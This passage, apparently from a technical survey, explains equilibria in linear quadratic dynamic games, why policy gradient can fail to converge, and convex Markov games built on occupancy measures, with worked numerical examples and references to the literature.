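The other players' controls do not appear in this matrix. It is positive definite whenever Q̄ᵢ is positive semidefinite and R̄ᵢ is positive definite, so each player's cost is a strictly convex quadratic in its own controls and the game is convex.

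Elimination is convenient for proofs but can be slow to compute with because it mixes all the time steps together. Di (2021), in *First-Order Algorithms for Unconstrained/Constrained Dynamic Games and Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems*, notes that general-purpose game solvers take time proportional to T³ per iteration, and develops methods that take time proportional to T by exploiting the order of the steps.

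The smallest example has one step and two players. The state starts at 1, player 1 applies u and player 2 applies v, so x₁ = 1 + u + v. Player 1's cost is x₁² + u² and player 2's is x₁² + v². Setting the derivative of player 1's cost with respect to u to zero gives 1 + 2u + v = 0, and player 2's condition is 1 + u + 2v = 0. The solution is u = v = −1/3. The state ends at 1/3, each player's cost is 2/9, and the total cost is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the players minimised the total cost, each would apply −0.4, the state would end at 0.2, and the total would be 0.40.

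Each player pushes too little because it ignores how its effort benefits the other player. The equilibrium minimizes a single function, (1 + u + v)² + u² + v², which counts the cost of the state once, whereas the total cost counts it once for each player. *Dynamic Potential Games with Constraints* (Zazo, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues, 2015) studies multi-step games that can likewise be solved as a single control problem, including a linear quadratic model of energy demand in a smart grid.

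The same numbers apply to two cars that start 1 km apart, where each minimizes the square of the remaining gap plus the square of the distance it drives. In equilibrium, each drives 1/3 km towards the other, leaving a gap of 1/3 km. Each car has its own position and dynamics, so a game with a shared state can sometimes be rewritten as a game with separate states and a shared cost.

### Limits on the controls and the existence of an equilibrium

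Linear limits on a player's own controls keep the game convex. If neither player in the one-step example can apply more than 0.25 in either direction, both apply −0.25 in equilibrium. With separate dynamics, each player's states can also be limited, for instance by a speed limit, a maximum battery charge or a required final position. These are all linear conditions on the player's own trajectory. A motor that must be either off or running at no less than 20% of its power breaks convexity, because the settings between 0 and 20% are excluded.

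A limit on a state that several players affect is also linear, but it is a shared constraint, like a limit on the combined flow over a road. If x₁ must not exceed 0.2 in the one-step example, player 1 needs u ≤ −0.8 − v. For open-loop games with such linear constraints, *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist, and *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) treats the problem without a final time.

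If the controls are unbounded, the action sets are not compact, and strictly convex costs do not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 controls x = 1 + u and player 2 controls y = v, with costs

f₁ = (x + 2y)² + u²

f₂ = (2x + y)² + v²

Both state weights are positive semidefinite and control is penalized. Player 1's best response satisfies u + v = −1/2, but player 2's satisfies u + v = −1. No pair of controls satisfies both equations, so the game has no equilibrium.

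If both controls must lie between −10 and 10, there is an equilibrium at u = 9.5 and v = −10. With limits of −100 and 100, there is one at u = 99.5 and v = −100. The general existence theorem for compact action sets applies to both games, but we learn little about the system being modelled from an equilibrium that depends entirely on the limits.

For unbounded controls, Chiu and colleagues show that a unique open-loop equilibrium exists if a matrix computed backwards in time is invertible at every step. In the example above, all four entries of this matrix equal 2, so it is not invertible.

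An infinite horizon adds another difficulty, because the total cost may be infinite. Suppose the state doubles at every step unless the players stop it. If player 2 stabilises the system, player 1 can do nothing and still have a finite cost, but if player 2 does nothing, player 1 must stabilise it alone. The controls that give player 1 a finite cost therefore depend on player 2's controls. Much of the literature assumes that every player could stabilise the system alone. *Open-loop nash equilibria in the non-cooperative infinite-planning horizon LQ game* assumes only that the players can stabilise it together, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium.

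### Open-loop and feedback equilibria

In an open-loop equilibrium, no player gains by changing its control sequence while the other sequences stay fixed. In a feedback equilibrium, no player gains by changing its rule while the other rules stay fixed. With a single step the two are the same, because the players know the starting state and have no later state to react to. Adding a second step to the example, so that x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + v₁, shows the difference. Player 1 now minimizes x₁² + x₂² + u₀² + u₁², and player 2 minimizes x₁² + x₂² + v₀² + v₁².

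To find the open-loop equilibrium, we set the derivatives with respect to all four controls to zero at once. Player 1's conditions are u₀ = −(x₁ + x₂) and u₁ = −x₂, and player 2's are the same. Together with the equations of motion, they give x₁ = 3/11 and x₂ = 1/11.

We find the feedback equilibrium by working backwards. From any state x₁, the last step is the one-step game scaled by x₁, so each player applies −x₁/3 and incurs a cost of (2/9)x₁² in that step. Including the cost x₁² of the state, each player expects a total cost of (11/9)x₁² after the first step. The first step is therefore a one-step game in which player 1 minimises (11/9)(1 + u₀ + v₀)² + u₀². Its equilibrium is u₀ = v₀ = −11/31.

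| | First control of each player | x₁ | Second control of each player | x₂ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | −0.414 | 0.172 | −0.069 | 0.034 | 0.414 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −0.364 | 0.273 | −0.091 | 0.091 | 0.446 |
| Feedback equilibrium | −0.355 | 0.290 | −0.097 | 0.097 | 0.458 |

Both players are worse off when they can observe the state and react to it. In the feedback game, if player 1 pushes less at the start, player 2 sees a larger x₁ and makes up for a third of the shortfall. Pushing less therefore hurts player 1 less than in the open-loop game, where player 2's second control stays the same, so both players push less with feedback. Başar and Zhu (2011) introduce a "price of information" to compare costs under the two kinds of strategy. In this example, costs are about 2.6% higher with feedback.

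An advantage of feedback equilibria is that they remain equilibria from any state at any time. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) describes open-loop equilibria as only weakly time consistent, meaning that the rest of the plan remains an equilibrium as long as everyone has followed it so far. If a gust of wind moves the state, the planned controls may no longer be best responses. Di simulated two fishing fleets that share a stock of fish. Random disturbances pushed the stock off its intended path when the fleets followed their open-loop plans. An approximate feedback rule kept the stock closer to the path, but the fishing effort became erratic.

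The open-loop and feedback equilibria differ less when players care little about one another's states. In the games of Chiu and colleagues, each player moves only its own state, so a player with an open-loop plan cannot influence the other states. Any part of its cost that depends only on those states is constant and does not affect the equilibrium. With feedback, the other players react to it, so it can influence their states and that part of the cost matters. Chiu and colleagues prove that the open-loop equilibrium solves the feedback equations of an auxiliary game without these parts, and they use this to bound the difference between the two equilibria by the size of the removed parts.

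If a two-player zero-sum linear quadratic game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, has a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same path of states. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) restates this result from earlier work.

With a finite horizon, the backward calculation works for any linear quadratic game. At each step, every player's future cost is a quadratic function of the next state, so the players face a convex game in their current controls. Solving this game gives the gains for that step and the quadratic functions for the step before. The resulting recursions are called coupled Riccati equations. The feedback equilibrium is unique exactly when a linear system for the gains has a unique solution at every step, according to *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025). So convexity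 helps with feedback strategies one step at a time, but it does not apply to the game in which each player chooses all of its gains at once.

### Why a search over gains is not convex

The cost of a linear quadratic regulator can be nonconvex in the feedback gains, even with one controller and two steps. Let x₀ = 1 and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with uₜ = −kₜxₜ, and let the cost be u₀² + u₁² + x₁² + x₂². The gains k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 9 bring the state to zero in one step and cost 1. The gains k₀ = 0 and k₁ = 1 cost 2. Halfway between them, at k₀ = 0.5 and k₁ = 5, the cost is 10.75, but a convex function would be at most 1.5 there. The final state is (1 − k₀)(1 − k₁), which is not linear in the gains because it contains their product.

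With an infinite horizon and a constant gain, even the set of usable gains can be nonconvex. Suppose the controller sets the next state directly, so xₜ₊₁ = uₜ. One rule turns the state (a, b) into (4b, 0), which becomes (0, 0) one step later. Another turns (a, b) into (0, 4a), which also becomes (0, 0). The average of the two rules turns (a, b) into (2b, 2a), so the state doubles in size at every step and the cost is infinite.

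*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact about stabilising gains to prove that linear quadratic games over feedback gains need not be convex games. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues, who list linear quadratic regulators as a source of convex games provided each cost is convex in the player's own decision. That condition holds when the decision is a control sequence but can fail when it is a gain.

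If the other players fix their gains, player i still faces an ordinary LQR problem, whose matrix A includes their reactions and which is convex in player i's control sequence. But the mapping between player i's gain and its controls depends on the other players' gains, and no single change of variables makes every player's problem convex at once.

Special structure can make the gains convex after all. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems*, consider a system in continuous time with a symmetric, negative definite state matrix, as in some models of power networks. Player i observes and controls only component i of the state, through a gain kᵢ between 0 and an upper limit. They prove that each cost is strictly convex in the player's own gain, so an equilibrium exists. For a single state that decays at rate a + k, with initial variance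 1 and control weight r, the cost is

(1 + rk²) / (2(a + k)) = ½[r(k − a) + (1 + ra²)/(a + k)]

The first term in the brackets is linear in k and the second is convex for k > −a. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is unique for two players when the matrix is strictly diagonally dominant (each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row), and conjecture that this also holds for more players.

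### Learning the gains by gradient descent

Policy gradient is a popular method in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. In a linear quadratic game, all players repeatedly adjust their gains at the same time, each taking a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest. With one player, this converges to the optimal gain even though the problem is not convex. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that it can fail with several players, even when they start very close to an equilibrium.

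Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, if the initial state varies in every direction, any point where all players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that each player faces an ordinary LQR when the others' gains are fixed, and in an LQR a zero gradient implies an optimal gain. The players may never settle, but if they do, they settle at an equilibrium.

The pseudo-gradient is the vector of the players' gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own gains. Along an eigenvector of its derivative matrix at the equilibrium, with eigenvalue λ, a gradient step of size γ multiplies a small deviation by 1 − γλ. The deviation therefore shrinks if λ is positive and γ is small, and grows if λ is negative. When some eigenvalues have negative real parts and the others have positive ones, the players converge to the equilibrium only from a set of starting points with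 measure zero, so a random start almost surely misses it.

Mazumdar and colleagues then looked for games with an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. Each game had two players, two state components and one control per player, so four gains in all. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game and checked the eigenvalues there. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had such an equilibrium. These percentages describe one family of small random games, but they show that the failures are not rare.

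They also simulated policy gradient in two of these games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using steps of size 0.05. In both, the players moved away and ended up in a cycle around the equilibrium, and the average of their gains over time also differed from the equilibrium. One of the games had the eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With that step size, a deviation along the eigenvector for −0.21 grows by about 1% per step, and smaller steps only slow this growth.

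Nonconvexity is not the whole explanation, because the same thing can happen with open-loop controls. Take the game without an equilibrium from above and replace the 2 in both costs by 3:

f₁ = (x + 3y)² + u²

f₂ = (3x + y)² + v²

This convex game has exactly one equilibrium, at u = −1.4 and v = 0.6. The matrix of derivatives has 4 on the diagonal and 6 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 10 and −2. If the players start with u slightly too high and v too low by the same amount, each gradient step of size 0.05 increases the error by 10%.

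Stronger convergence results are known for zero-sum games. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves convergence for three methods that nest one player's gradient steps inside the other's, although the cost is neither convex in one player's gains nor concave in the other's.

In *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) found conditions under which policy gradient does converge in games with any costs and any number of players. They use a finite horizon, let the gains change over time, and add random noise to the state. They assume a unique equilibrium and require the noise to exceed a bound that depends on the game and the initial gains. The noise does not change the equilibrium gains, but it moves the state in every direction, which gives the players better information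 about how to adjust their gains. Their main result is for the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by the inverse covariance of the state. The ordinary version also converges under a stronger noise condition.

The bound is hard to satisfy because it generally grows at least exponentially with the horizon, and the two numerical examples that satisfy it have horizons of only one and two steps. In large populations it holds automatically if each player's influence on the state is inversely proportional to the number of players. Hambly and colleagues also reran the setup of Mazumdar and colleagues with a finite horizon, and the players reached the equilibrium for suitable initial gains and step sizes. In another experiment, the players converged with less noise than the theorem requires.

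*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) concluded that the convergence of policy gradient in these games was not fully understood, and that natural policy gradient could also fail in games without noise. Results from 2026 add conditions under which learning works. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses independent gradient descent using a single function that approximates every player's change in cost, much like the function that the one-step equilibrium minimises.

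Other work uses policy iteration, which computes the cost of the current gains and then solves for better ones. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for convergence from a starting point near the equilibrium. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) studies systems with sudden random jumps and proves that, near an equilibrium and under an added assumption, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence assuming that the equilibrium is stable, which is not true in the counterexamples of Mazumdar and colleagues.

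## Markov decision processes as convex games

A control sequence fixed in advance works poorly when what happens next depends partly on chance. For example, a taxi driver heading for the airport may pick up a passenger going elsewhere, and the driver's next decision depends on where the taxi ends up. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such problems. The player needs a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the cost is generally not convex in that rule, just as it was not convex in the feedback gains of a linear quadratic regulator. For an MDP, however, a change of variables makes the problem convex. With several players, this change works fully if each player moves through its own states, but only partly if they share one state.

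### The occupancy measure

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. A player who takes action a in state s incurs cost c(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The starting state is s with probability μ₀(s). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

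μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected discounted cost, multiplied by this factor, is the sum of c(s, a)μ(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which is linear in μ.

The frequencies must satisfy one linear equation per state. The probability of being in s′ at the start is μ₀(s′). The probability of being there at step t + 1 is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of the probability of that pair at step t, multiplied by P(s′|s, a). If we weight each step by its discount and add up, we get

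Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s, a)μ(s, a)

This equation resembles the flow conservation condition at a node in a road network. The left side is the flow through s′, and the right side is the flow entering from outside plus the flow arriving from other states. A fraction 1 − γ of the flow disappears at every step, so loops cannot make the solution set unbounded. Together with μ ≥ 0, the equations describe a compact convex set.

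To recover the policy, divide each frequency by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′)

If the total is zero, the player never visits s and the policy there can be anything. Conversely, every nonnegative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of the policy recovered from it, because the equations have only one solution once the policy is fixed. The player can therefore choose μ instead of π, and the MDP becomes a linear program. Li (2023), in *Scalable Coordination of Intelligent Vehicles in Shared Markovian Dynamics*, derives a finite-horizon version and shows that its dual is the linear program whose unknowns are the lowest expected future costs from each state.

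### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, A and B, the player starts in A, and the discount factor is 1/2. In each state the player can stay or switch to the other state. The flow equations are

μ(A, stay) + μ(A, switch) = 1/2 + ½[μ(A, stay) + μ(B, switch)]

μ(B, stay) + μ(B, switch) = ½[μ(A, switch) + μ(B, stay)]

Suppose the player switches from A with probability 1/2 and stays in B once it gets there. It is still in A at step t with probability (1/2)ᵗ, so the frequency of A is ½(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Staying in A and switching to B each get half of this, and staying in B gets the remaining 1/3, so all three state-action pairs that the player visits have frequency 1/3. The first flow equation holds, since 2/3 = 1/2 + 1/6, and dividing the frequency of switching (1/3) by the frequency of A (2/3) gives back the switching probability of 1/2.

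Now compare two other policies, which also stay in B. "Always stay" never leaves A, and "always switch" leaves A at the first step.

| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | Switching probability in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average of the two occupancies | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Switch with probability 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

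The average of the two occupancy measures is a valid occupancy measure, but its switching probability is 1/3, not 1/2. It describes a player who tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide between the two policies. The player spends all of its discounted time in A under "always stay" and half of it there under "always switch". "Always switch" therefore accounts for one third of the total discounted time spent in A.

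This is why the variable in the convex game is the occupancy measure and not the policy. Suppose B costs 1 per step and A is free. A player who switches from A with probability p, and then stays in B, has cost p/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 this is 1/3, but a convex function would be at most 1/4 there, the average of the costs at p = 0 and p = 1. The same cost is μ(B, stay), which is linear in μ.

The cost can also be a nonlinear convex function of μ. For example, if a player should spend a quarter of its time in B, its cost might be (μ(B) − 1/4)², where μ(B) is the total frequency of B. No fixed cost per step can produce this function, because whether another step in B helps depends on how much time the player spends there overall. The best policy may then have to randomise.

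### Players with their own chains

When several players each have their own states and actions, and no player can affect another's transitions, each player's feasible occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, as a driver's flows did. If each player's cost is also convex in its own occupancy measure, this is a convex game, and Li uses Rosen's existence theorem to show that an equilibrium exists.

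*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) studies players who observe only their own states and actions but whose costs depend on everyone's states and actions. Costs are long-run averages, so μ(s, a) is the long-run share of time a player spends in state s taking action a, and the flow equations have no starting term. Because the players move independently, the long-run frequency of a combination of states and actions is the product of the players' separate frequencies. Each expected cost is then a sum of fixed costs, each multiplied by one frequency from every player, so the game is multilinear, like a finite game in mixed strategies.

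One example is a set of mobile phones that transmit to one base station. Each phone's state is the quality of its radio channel, which only that phone knows. The phones' signals interfere with one another. Each phone chooses its transmission power to send as much information as possible within a limit on its average power, and it can change its channel by turning its antenna.

A simplified version with two phones shows how the constraint works. Each phone's channel is good in half of the time slots and bad in the other half, whatever the phone does. Sending delivers 2 units of data in a good slot and 1 in a bad slot, or half as much if the other phone sends in the same slot. If the other phone sends in a share σ of the slots, a phone delivers on average

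[2μ(good, send) + μ(bad, send)](1 − σ/2)

For fixed σ, this is linear in the phone's own frequencies. Suppose each phone may send in at most three quarters of the slots. Its best response is to send in every good slot and use the remaining quarter of all slots for bad ones. The recovered policy sends in a bad slot with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. In equilibrium both phones do this, and each delivers about 0.78 units per slot. No deterministic policy does as well, because sending in every slot exceeds the limit and sending only in good slots leaves part of the allowance unused.

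Altman and colleagues also allow a player's limits, such as a limit on the average interference at the base station, to depend on the other players' strategies, as with the shared constraints of a later section. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they assume that each player has some policy that meets all its limits with a margin to spare, whatever the others do. They also assume that under every stationary policy, one that does not change over time, a player's state has a single long-run distribution. A best response is then a solution of a linear program, the solutions form a convex set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) characterises the equilibria of the same class of games through a mathematical program.

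The product rule does not hold for discounted occupancy measures. Suppose two players each follow "always switch" in the two-state example. Both are in A at the first step and in B afterwards. Each has a discounted frequency of 1/2 in A, so the product is 1/4, but the discounted frequency of both being in A at once is 1/2. One remedy is to use long-run averages, as Altman and colleagues do, although the rule would still fail for two chains that alternate in sync between two states. Li instead records a separate probability for every time step, because the probabilities of independent players do multiply at any single step.

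Several learning methods use the long-run version. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) writes the players' problem in terms of occupancy measures instead of policies because the payoffs are simpler in that form. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (2023) and *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) extend the approach to players who do not know the transition probabilities, and use online learning methods to find an approximate equilibrium.

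### Collisions and congestion between independent chains

Li applies time-indexed occupancies to vehicles that must avoid one another. Write xⱼ(t, s) for the probability that vehicle j is in place s at time t. Vehicle i then meets at least one other vehicle there with probability

1 − Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − xⱼ(t, s))

Vehicle i incurs a cost for each place it visits, equal to this probability multiplied by a weight. This cost does not depend on vehicle i's own probabilities, so the vehicle's expected cost is linear in its own occupancy measure. Each vehicle therefore faces an ordinary MDP when the others' plans are fixed.

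Li uses the Frank-Wolfe method to compute an equilibrium. In each round, every vehicle calculates its current costs, finds the best policy for those costs by dynamic programming, and moves its occupancy measure partway towards that policy's occupancy measure. Averaging occupancies rather than policies keeps each intermediate plan feasible and lets the costs fall in a controlled way.

Li tested the model on 75 aircraft that left two Paris airports on 3 July 2017. Each aircraft tried to keep to its flight plan but had a 95% probability of reaching the waypoint it aimed for. Collision risk was defined as the probability that an aircraft shares a place with another within the same time interval. The highest risk was 94% under the original plans and fell to about 3% within ten rounds, as aircraft deviated from their plans despite being penalized for it. The test was a simulation with simplified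 dynamics, so these figures don't measure how safe real traffic would be.

If a vehicle's cost depends on its own probabilities, the cost may no longer be convex. In an example of Li's, a single player chooses once between two actions and takes the second with probability x. Its cost is 2(1 − x) + x(3 − 2x). At x = 0 the actions have prices of 2 and 3, so taking the first seems optimal. But at x = 1 the price of the second action is only 1, and the player's total cost falls from 2 to 1. Li proves that comparing prices does identify equilibria if the prices are the slopes of the player's cost and each player's cost is convex in its own occupancy measure.

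An MDP congestion game replaces the separate vehicles with a large population of very small players. It extends the Wardrop model of road traffic to drivers who face random transitions, such as ride-hail drivers whose next neighbourhood depends on their passengers. The variable is the share of the population in each state taking each action at each time. At equilibrium, every action in use has the lowest expected cost from its state onwards. *Adaptive Constraint Satisfaction for Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (2019) finds the equilibrium by minimising a potential function, whose slopes are the players' costs. *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (2019) shows that the equilibrium is unique if the potential, written in terms of costs, is strictly convex. This holds, for example, when the cost of each action rises strictly with the number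 of players who use it.

### Players who share a state

In many games the players act on a common state. Two robots in a narrow corridor can block each other, and a poor move by one changes what the other can do next. The standard model is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which the next state depends on all players' actions. With the other players' policies fixed, player i faces an MDP with transition probabilities

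Pᵢ(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Πⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ(aⱼ|s)

where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. Player i's flow equations contain these probabilities, so the others' policies alter its feasible occupancy measures.

Suppose now that the state in the two-state example changes only if both players choose to switch, a rule from an example in *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt et al., 2025). Player 1 cannot reach B if player 2 always stays, but has the same options as before if player 2 always switches. Player 1's set is convex in both cases, but it depends on what player 2 does.

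The set of occupancy measures that the players can produce together is not convex either. Suppose both switch from A with probability p and stay in B. Each then has frequencies (1 − p)/(1 + p²), p/(1 + p²) and p²/(1 + p²) for staying in A, switching in A and being in B. These are (1, 0, 0) for p = 0 and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for p = 1. Their average, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), requires each player to switch from A with probability 1/3. But the state would then leave A with probability 1/9 per step, so the frequency of B would be 1/10 instead of the required 1/4.

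A game with a shared state is therefore not a convex game in the sense of Fang and colleagues. With policies as actions, the action sets are fixed and convex but the costs are not convex, while with occupancy measures the costs can be convex but the action sets depend on the other players. A deviation also has to hold the other players' policies fixed, not their occupancy measures. If player 1 stops switching, both players remain in A, and player 2's occupancy measure changes although its policy does not.

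### Convex Markov games

Gemp and colleagues call a game a convex Markov game if the players share a finite set of states and each player's cost is continuous and convex in its own occupancy measure. If the costs are linear, the game is an ordinary Markov game. Convex costs can also express goals that cannot be broken into a cost for each step, such as visiting many different states, imitating a reference player, making two outcomes equally frequent, or keeping a dangerous action below a certain frequency.

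When the other players' policies are fixed, player i's best occupancy measures solve a convex problem and form a convex set, but the corresponding policies need not form one. In the two-state example, suppose a player starts in A and switches from A with probability p and from B with probability q. The frequency of switching from A is then p(1 + q)/(1 + p + q). If the cost is the squared difference between this frequency and 1/3, the policies (p, q) = (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 1) both have zero cost and are best responses. Their average, (0.45, 0.5), gives a frequency of about 0.346 and a positive cost, so it is not a best response.

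The usual proof that a Markov game has an equilibrium relies on Kakutani's theorem, which requires convex sets of best responses. The proof also uses a value for each state, the lowest expected cost from that state onwards. There are no such values when costs depend on overall frequencies. An equilibrium in which players randomise over whole policies is easy to obtain, but a player would then have to learn a probability distribution over a continuum of policies.

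Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without this extra randomisation exists. Their simpler proof uses Debreu's theorem of 1952, which assumes contractibility instead of convexity. A set is contractible if we can shrink it continuously to one of its points without leaving it. Every convex set is contractible, and so is a curve with two ends, but a ring is not. The proof has three steps.

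- Each player's set of policies is compact and convex, and the others cannot change it. The occupancy measures vary continuously with the policies, so the costs do too.
- The lowest cost a player can reach therefore varies continuously with the others' policies.
- The best occupancy measures form a convex set, which is contractible, and the corresponding set of policies is contractible as well.

The last step is clear if the game can start in any state, because every state then has a positive frequency. Occupancy measures and policies therefore correspond one to one, and we can carry the shrinking over from one set to the other. If some states may never occur, the correspondence need not be one to one, and the continuity property that Gemp and colleagues cite does not by itself preserve contractibility. When the costs are differentiable, the existence result does not depend on this step,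 because a later proof covers those games in a different way.

### Searching for equilibria of convex Markov games

Gemp and colleagues look for equilibria by minimising an upper bound on the players' regrets. They derive the bound from convexity in the occupancy measure, but they search over policies because each player can change its own policy without making another player's infeasible.

As in repeated play, when the other players' policies are fixed, a player can reduce its convex cost by at most the decrease along the tangent at its current occupancy measure. The player can only move in directions that keep the flow equations satisfied, so only the gradient's projection onto those directions matters. Two occupancy measures are at most √2 apart because each is a probability vector. The player's regret is therefore at most √2 times the length of the projected gradient.

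If a player never uses some action at an equilibrium, the projected gradient there may not be zero, which would make the regret bound too large. Gemp and colleagues therefore add a bonus for the entropy of the occupancy measure, which makes each player use every action at least a little. A bonus with weight τ adds at most τ log(|S||Aᵢ|) to the bound on player i's regret, where |S| and |Aᵢ| are the numbers of states and of player i's actions. The algorithm reduces the sum of the squared projected gradients by gradient descent and lowers τ in stages. It is not guaranteed to converge, and it requires the transition probabilities.

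The experiments covered seven small games with two or three players. The reported regret is the largest of any player, not the sum. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round, and the state is what both did in the previous round. The scaled payoffs are 2/3 each for mutual cooperation and 1/3 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two competing methods found the equilibrium in which both players always defect and earn 1/3. The new method found a policy that cooperates with probability 0.73 after mutual cooperation and defects with probability 0.81 after mutual defection. Each player earned 0.47.

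The likely reason is the entropy bonus. Early in the search it rewards players for visiting all states, including mutual cooperation, and some cooperation remains when the bonus shrinks. Rewarding the entropy of the policy instead would have a weaker effect, since a player can randomise in every state and still rarely visit some of them.

In a second experiment, the bonus rewarded similarity to how people had played the same game in a laboratory. The resulting policy cooperated after mutual cooperation with probability 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the human players. This small change in behaviour raised earnings from 0.46 to 0.48 and cut the largest regret, the most a player could gain by deviating, from 0.47 to 0.00014.

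Other experiments kept the extra terms in the cost permanently. In one, two robots collected packages from a shared pickup point, where moving fast was dangerous if both were present. When both were there and the cost had no safety term, 69% of their moves were fast. A penalty on each robot, which applied once such moves took up more than 10% of its total discounted time, reduced the 69% to 42%.

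In another game, two players preferred different concerts but earned nothing if they went to different ones. The cost penalised any difference between how often they met at each concert. In all ten trials, each player chose its favourite 60% of the time. They met equally often at each concert, but missed each other 52% of the time and earned 1.2 on average. Taking turns between the concerts would have earned them 2.5 each and been almost perfectly fair. A convex cost for fairness can thus lead to a fair equilibrium in which both players earn little.

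In the hardest test, two agents had to pass through a narrow doorway to reach a joint goal. The final policies earned each agent 24.5, and the largest regret was 1.7, about 7% of that. All the other experiments took about a minute on one processor, not counting the time to compute the exact regrets.

### From gradients to equilibria

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, give a shorter existence proof that also tells players what to look for. It rests on a property called gradient domination. For each player i, with the other policies fixed,

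regretᵢ(π) ≤ C · max over π̃ᵢ of ∇ᵢuᵢ(π)·(πᵢ − π̃ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's cost as a function of all players' policies, ∇ᵢuᵢ is the gradient of that cost with respect to player i's own policy, and π̃ᵢ ranges over all of player i's policies. The maximum is the largest reduction in cost that the gradient predicts. If it is zero, the player has no regret, even though its cost is not convex in its policy.

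The proof first uses the tangent to the cost at the current policy. Since the cost is convex in the occupancy measures, the tangent bounds how much any change can reduce it. The tangent is linear, so it assigns a fixed cost to each state-action pair, and the player faces an ordinary MDP with those costs. Earlier work had already proved gradient domination for ordinary MDPs. The two problems have the same gradient at the current policy, so the bound also holds for the original problem.

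The constant C measures how hard some states are to reach. It is at most 1/((1 − γ) minₛ μ₀(s)), which is 200 if the discount factor γ is 1/2 and the least likely starting state has probability 1%. If the game can never start in some states, C may not be finite. Suppose γ is 1/2 and a player who starts in state A can stay or switch between A and B. Every step from A costs 1. In B, staying costs 3 and switching costs nothing. A player who always stays has a total cost of 1 (after scaling by 1 − γ). Switching from A more often raises this cost, because the player would then stay in B. Changing its choice in B has no effect, because it never gets there. The slope of the cost is therefore not negative in any direction, but switching in both states would lower the cost to 2/3. If the game sometimes starts in B, the slope is negative in the direction of switching there. In linear quadratic games,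 Mazumdar and colleagues needed a starting state that varied in every direction for the same reason.

With gradient domination, we can prove that an equilibrium exists using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to ordinary functions rather than sets of best responses. If every player takes a step against its own gradient and then returns to the nearest valid policy, this defines a continuous map from the compact, convex set of joint policies to itself, so the map leaves some joint policy unchanged. At that joint policy, no player can lower its cost to first order by changing its own policy, so by gradient domination no player has any regret. If the game cannot start in every state, we can add a small starting probability to each state, find an equilibrium, and let the added probabilities go to zero. The costs are continuous, so a limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the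 original game.

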